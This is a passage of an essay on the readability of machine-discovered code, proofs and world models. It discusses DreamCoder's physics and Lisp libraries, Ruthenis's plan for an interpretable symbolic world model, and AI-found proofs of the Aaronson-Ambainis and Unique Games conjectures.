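The compact edition uses as little code as possible. The readable edition has about four times as much code, with a clearer structure, navigation guides and much more documentation. Both are far shorter than the original, but Sernau's team evidently didn't expect the shortest version to be the easiest to read.

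Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition proves the same five theorems, word for word, and that six checkers accepted it. A rewritten proof is easier to verify than a rewritten ordinary program, because it only has to reach the same statement by valid steps, while a program must keep its behaviour on every input. Sernau's team could therefore replace any part of the argument without showing that the new part resembled the old one. Passing the checks does not guarantee that the rewrite preserves the original ideas, though it probably keeps the main ones because the team worked from the original.

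Mathematicians can follow some of the argument so far. With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, covering the original hypothesis but not its generalisation. The version of 22 November, which predates the shorter proof, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two supporting estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proves. Readers can see why the hypothesis follows from the inequality, but they have to rely on the Lean code for the inequality. Lean doesn't check the guide, so people will have to judge whether its account of the proof is accurate.

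### Comments that a computer can check

Compilers and Lean ignore comments, so a false comment never makes a program or a proof fail. A second language model can review the comments, but Heumann's reviewing agent shows that a plausible justification may be enough for the model to accept them.

Some comments can become checks. In the evolved rule for Feynman integrals whose comment mistook the sum `nz` for a count of non-zero entries, someone could have expressed the comment as an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false:

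```
assert nz == number_of_nonzero(entries)
```

The program would have stopped at the first list where the sum and the count differ, exposing the mistake. This works for comments about what code computes, provided the tests include such a list.

Comments about why the code does something are harder to check. No assertion can establish why the function in Snowboard Kids 2 never passes on a number below 4. The rest of the game may suggest a reason, and the original developers might remember it. Code found by automated search may have no such reason. A language model asked to document the evolved rule against lists with more than four even numbers could easily invent a purpose for it, and the documented version would still pass every equivalence test.

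## Domains that people do not already understand

Naming, refactoring and decompiling all depend on a person or language model recognising what a piece of code does, which is easiest when the idea already has a name. Most of the functions that made DreamCoder well known, such as `map`, `filter` and the polygon, had names long before the system built them. Its two most ambitious experiments started from far less built-in knowledge, but also produced ideas that people could look up.

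### Rediscovered physics and programming

In the first experiment, Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from cheat sheets for two American exams. For each one, they gave the system numerical examples that obey the equation, and it had to find a program for that equation. The starting language had arithmetic and a few general list functions, such as `map` and `fold`, but no vectors or forces. After eight wake-sleep cycles, DreamCoder had found programs for 93% of the equations.

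It first built the basic operations of vector algebra, storing each vector as a list of numbers. One of these is the inner product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results. It then used this vocabulary to build a general form for inverse-square laws. A simplified version of such a chain, with readable names, would be:

```
inner(u, v)             = (fold + 0 (multiply-items u v))
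inverse_square(a, b, r) = (/ (* a b) (inner r r))
```

Here `a` and `b` are two masses or two electric charges, and `r` lists how far apart they are in each direction. If `r` is `[3 4 0]`, its inner product with itself is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25, the square of the distance. Masses of 50 and 2 then attract each other with a force of 100 / 25 = 4. The same function covers Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force, because the researchers used units in which the constants in both laws equal 1.

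A physicist would recognise this function at a glance, even under the name `f7`. Someone who had never met an inverse-square law could still follow the arithmetic and calculate a force, but could not tell from the code what `a` and `b` stand for, because the formula fits masses and charges equally well. The researchers knew because they had generated the data from famous equations. The examples therefore came already sorted into the right quantities, whereas the physicists who discovered these laws had to do the scientific work of finding out which quantities mattered.

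In the second experiment, DreamCoder invented `map` from the primitives of 1959 Lisp. After roughly five days on 64 processors, it could solve all 20 of its introductory programming tasks. It first invented `fold`, which reduces a list to a result, and then `unfold`, which grows a list from a starting value. `unfold` can turn 3 into `[3 2 1]` by repeatedly writing down the number and subtracting one until it reaches zero. DreamCoder defined all its other recursive functions in terms of these two. `map` and `filter` are variations on `fold`, while the function that looks up an item by its position uses both.

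Nobody had programmed the system to organise its library this way, but the computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons had described the same organisation in 2003 as "origami programming", so the researchers could compare the library with his description. The tasks also resembled beginners' programming exercises, which teachers choose partly because they give practice with standard functions.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to unfamiliar concepts, DreamCoder learned text patterns from columns of web data, with five example strings for each pattern. From strings such as `-00:16:05.9` and `-00:19:52.9`, it learned a pattern that can also produce `-00:93:53.2`. Ellis and colleagues remark that people may find such concepts unfamiliar but can readily learn them. This is plausible because the pattern consists of digits, colons and other familiar parts. But if the strings are times, the new one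 is wrong, since minutes stop at 59. Readers can notice the error only because they know how clocks work, and in a domain that nobody understands, they would have no such knowledge to check a program against.

Ellis and colleagues prefer systems that start with rich built-in knowledge, including concepts like those people have, over systems that learn everything from scratch. Rebuilding the functions of Lisp took about a year of total processor time. They acknowledge that they chose problems with crisp symbolic solutions and that much real-world data is far messier.

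Researchers could test how much the readers' own knowledge contributed. They could give the physics library, with its functions numbered instead of named, to people who have never studied vectors, and ask them to predict what each function returns. No published study appears to have done this.

### A model a billion times larger

Even if people can learn a few unfamiliar functions, a model of the whole world might contain far too many. Steven Byrnes and Tan Zhi Xuan argued about this in the comments under Wentworth's 2022 post. Byrnes accepts that a program for drawing characters can have a readable structure, but expects researchers to work up to a model that covers everything from the usual colour of tyres to fashion etiquette and mathematicians' proof tricks. That model might be a billion times more complicated, and Byrnes fears that its structure would no longer be readable. Byrnes also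 asks how anyone could automatically put English labels on the intuitions of the physicist Edward Witten thinking about mathematics, or of Martin Luther King writing a speech.

Xuan replied that large, readable models already exist, and gave three examples. Unity is a game engine with a configurable model of the physical world. Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates how epidemics spread around the world. Such models may be too complex for any one person to understand, but Xuan considers them far more interpretable and useful than neural networks that learn from data.

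The number of pages in a model matters less than how much else a person must know to read one of them. Suppose the character model filled one page and the world model a billion. At one page a minute, one person would need about 1,900 years without a break to read the world model, but 8,300 people could finish it in one year of ordinary working days. This works only if each page makes sense with the help of a few others. If every page depends on a long chain of unfamiliar definitions, as in DreamCoder's maze program, each reader has to learn the whole chain first.

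Xuan's simulators do well by this standard because people designed them to. Their programmers divided the work into parts that small teams could understand, chose the names and wrote the documentation. Most of what they wrote down was also established theory, such as optics or the mathematics of epidemics. A renderer contains the laws of light but not the scene, which an artist must supply, so it needs to contain much less information than a model of the whole world.

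The simulators therefore show that large symbolic models can be inspectable, but not that a learning system would produce one. Xuan conceded that learning such a model was the difficult part and that program synthesis was still in its infancy. Language models have since written world models that run to thousands of lines and use sensible names. This is some progress, but most of these models were for games whose rules people already knew.

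Byrnes agreed with Xuan that program-like models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but still worried that neither would be readable in a system with human-level general intelligence. On this view, the advantage of programs is a reason to start working on their readability immediately.

Xuan also thought that readable models might perform worse on low-level visual patterns, but not on things like furniture, which consist of parts in a regular arrangement. If Xuan is right, people might be able to read how a model puts a chair together but not how it recognises the chair's legs in a photograph.

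### A plan for a readable model of the world

In *Research Agenda*, the AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes building what Xuan left open: a process that would turn data about the world into a symbolic model, with no agent acting on that model. The process could use neural networks or any other method, as long as its output is symbolic. People would read the model to learn new things, such as how to make AI safe. Ruthenis compares this reading to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

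Ruthenis expects this output to be readable partly because of how people think. Human working memory is small, yet people understand complicated things by splitting them up, for example by explaining the body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. Each step is simple for someone who has understood the earlier ones. Ruthenis infers that the world itself must have a structure that allows such descriptions, and draws on a research programme about "natural abstractions" to define it. The parts of a system should be independent of one another once its overall state is known:

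```
P(x1, x2 | s) = P(x1 | s) × P(x2 | s)
```

Suppose `x1` and `x2` are the readings of two slightly inaccurate thermometers in a room, and `s` is the temperature. The readings rise and fall together, but for someone who knows the temperature, one reading gives no further information about the other. The readings have the temperature in common, so storing it once, along with the two small errors, takes less space than storing both readings in full. Ruthenis expects a powerful enough compression process to find all such shared quantities, so nobody would need to define readability separately.

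The model might still be in a language that people cannot read. To prevent this, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people know, such as Python. If some other language suited the world better, the process would have to define it first, and the definition would count too:

```
total length = definition of the new language, in Python
             + model written in the new language
```

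A neural network would be a long definition, because each of its weights adds to the length. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps. A reader could start anywhere in the model, look up unfamiliar terms until reaching definitions in plain Python, and then work forwards again.

This is much the same objective as DreamCoder's, applied to the whole world. It shares the weakness that compression can produce abstractions that correspond to no familiar idea, such as Stitch's `fn0` and DreamCoder's maze functions. Ruthenis expects some needlessly clever code of this kind but thinks practical adjustments could deal with it.

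A more basic difficulty is that the shortest exact description of a system may omit the concepts people use to understand it. For Langton's ant, the shortest exact description of the pattern after a million steps is probably the ant's rules plus the number of steps. Defining the highway would only add length, because running the rules produces it anyway. Similarly, the shortest exact description of a room might consist of physical laws and the positions of particles, without a word for "temperature" or "chair".

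If a compression process were also scored on running time, defining the highway could improve its score, because the repeating cycle lets it calculate the millionth step without simulating the earlier ones. Ruthenis wants a model that takes such shortcuts, much as mathematicians write sin(x) instead of an infinite sum, but a preference for short descriptions is not enough to produce them.

### Objections to the plan

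The post divides the task into three subproblems: learning abstractions from samples, recognising them when they take a new form, and cutting raw data into suitable samples. The first two depend on each other, because recognising an abstraction requires having learned it, and learning it requires recognising its instances. The post presents no working system. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for the third subproblem, but hoped to finish in three to five years.

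One commenter, who works on related theory, thought the plan would need a revolution in program induction (learning programs from data) or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answered that different tools can make a hard problem easier, just as cars let people travel at 120 km/h without faster horses. The commenter replied that researchers in program induction had already used neural networks and layered representations for years, and asked whether the work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis called this a good question but chose to answer in private, so the objection has no answer in the public discussion.

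Another commenter disputed the claim that people can read their own model of the world. People can ride bicycles and touch-type without being able to explain how. Nearly everyone can form grammatical sentences, but most have to be taught the rules of grammar. Ruthenis conceded that people cannot break most of their concepts down into basic operations, but replied that they can consciously use an enormous number of concepts, including all of science.

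The commenter did not accept science as a fair example because it is a collective effort and can build only on steps that people can explain to one another. Much of what happens in a single scientist's mind, such as a sense for promising problems, is hard to explain. This objection seems right, and it weakens the argument from human understanding, since textbooks are full of readable ideas partly because unreadable ones were left out. The commenter guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a readable model extracted from a future GPT-10 might be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

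A third objection relies on a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. Roughly, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex whole can still consist of simple parts. Nobody could hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but people can use it because they look up one article at a time. The theorem allows this, since it doesn't constrain how a program is organised. But Wikipedia, like Xuan's simulators, is readable because people wrote it for other people.

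### Learning from a new proof

Mathematics now offers some evidence about results that people did not already know. FunSearch's cap sets were an early case, and in 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems in large numbers. Mathematicians can try to learn from the proofs, although they are written in a language people made.

One of the problems was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

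```
f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5·x4 + 0.2·x1·x2 + 0.1·x3
```

| Bit | Change when it flips | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 if x2 is 1, otherwise none | 0.02 |
| x2 | 0.2 if x1 is 1, otherwise none | 0.02 |
| x3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| x4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The conjecture states that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree, however many bits there are. It matters for quantum computing because a polynomial of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer answers yes. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can estimate this probability on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit. A quantum computer therefore could not answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

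Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. Two days after the 6 November announcement, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did not yet understand the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

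Four of those experts published their account on 10 November. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into four main steps and relates each to earlier work. A central idea is the fractional certificate, which, for a given input, assigns each bit a weight so that flipping any set of bits changes the polynomial's value by at most their total weight. In the example above, weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 work for every input, and their sum, 1.0, is the certificate's cost.

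The proof shows that cheap certificates guarantee an influential bit. For a function that answers only yes or no, one version is:

```
largest influence ≥ (share of yes × share of no)
                    / (median cost for yes × median cost for no)
```

As far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved even a simpler version of this for ordinary certificates. But researchers had studied fractional certificates for more than a decade and had connected them to the conjecture in 2023. The AI system's inequality was new, but specialists already knew what its terms meant.

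Blanc and colleagues kept all the key ideas but proved a weaker result to simplify the presentation. For a variance of 0.1 and a degree of 10, and ignoring constant factors, the original proof guarantees an influence of about 3 × 10^-9, while theirs guarantees 10^-20. Either bound is enough for the conjecture, which requires only some fixed power.

Another group reused part of the proof in a different argument, which is better evidence of understanding than summarising it. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) had worked on their own approach for four months with ChatGPT's help but were missing one ingredient. The inequality about certificates was that ingredient, and they proved the special case they needed from scratch. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* gives their proof, which is much shorter than the original and was published four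 days after the original 60-page paper.

However, both groups were unusually well prepared. In August, Blanc and colleagues had proved a special case of the conjecture's consequence for quantum computers, and PSI had given them the proof before the announcement. They also used Anthropic's public models while working on their account. Specialists with AI assistance can therefore understand such a proof within weeks, but the case does not show that most mathematicians could.

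### From a new algorithm to an alien code

A second case is an algorithm, which is closer to a learned program than a proof is. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that always finds one in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods either relied on random choices or took very slightly longer. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers say they carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

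The work followed the same order as with AlphaEvolve's hypercube program. The researchers were able to simplify the algorithm, which suggests that they understood it well. But their account does not show how readable the AI's first version was, or whether others find the final one easy to follow.

Other AI proofs have been much harder to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She needed an AI model to assemble the basic guarantees of one component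 from claims scattered throughout the paper.

Moshkovitz was most struck by a code at the centre of the proof. In this field, a code is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that quick checks can detect errors. This one was not a standard code, such as the long code or the short code. She described it as a "crazy recursive construction" and "alien craziness". It is the closest parallel in these proofs to an invented function, because it is a new object with a layered definition that serves a purpose in the proof.

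These were text messages from the first evening, so they are weak evidence about what experts can eventually understand. Moshkovitz also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, and expected that people would have a lot to learn from the machines.

### Proof without understanding

In his lecture notes on AI and mathematics, Williamson warns that mathematicians can no longer count on proof and understanding to go together. For centuries, they have used proof as a stand-in for understanding, which is hard to measure directly. This worked because people rarely found a proof without understanding why the theorem was true. Williamson applies Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, and expects increasingly powerful systems to "provide proofs without understanding".

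Checking a proof became separate from understanding it long before current AI. In the 1970s, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check thousands of cases. A later computer proof showed that if every whole number is coloured red or blue, some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, must have a single colour. That proof takes up 200 terabytes. A person can check any one of its steps, but reading more of them would not explain why the result is true.

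The Aaronson-Ambainis case does not refute Williamson's warning, because the experts' understanding came from additional work after Lean had accepted the proof. A system that stops once a checker accepts its proof does not do that work, and neither does a program-synthesis system that stops once its code passes the tests.

### How far proofs resemble invented libraries

A lemma in a proof is much like an invented function. Later parts of the proof can use it without repeating its contents, and lemmas can depend on one another many layers deep. But each lemma comes with a statement of exactly what it establishes, and a checker such as Lean can guarantee that the statement is correct. Huffstutler and colleagues could tell from its statement that the certificate inequality was what they needed. An invented function normally has only a definition and perhaps a name, and the name can be badly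 wrong, as with LILO's `replace_first_occurrence`. To use a deep library as safely as a chain of lemmas, people would need a precise, proven description of each function.

Mathematicians developed the language of polynomials and certificates, and AI models learned it from their writings. DreamCoder has no human writings to learn from and builds its functions from whatever recurs in its solutions. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture therefore shows that experts can learn new combinations of human concepts from a machine. It is less certain that they can also learn concepts a machine invented, and the code in the Unique Games proof may be a better test of that.

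Unlike a proof, a model of the world also has to match something outside mathematics. Suppose a system learned a model of a poorly understood disease from blood tests. A doctor might follow how `f12` combines the measurements and still not know what it corresponds to in the body, which is the problem Wentworth raised about labels. More reading would not settle this, so researchers would have to form a guess, perhaps that `f12` tracks the activity of a certain kind of cell, and test it with an experiment.
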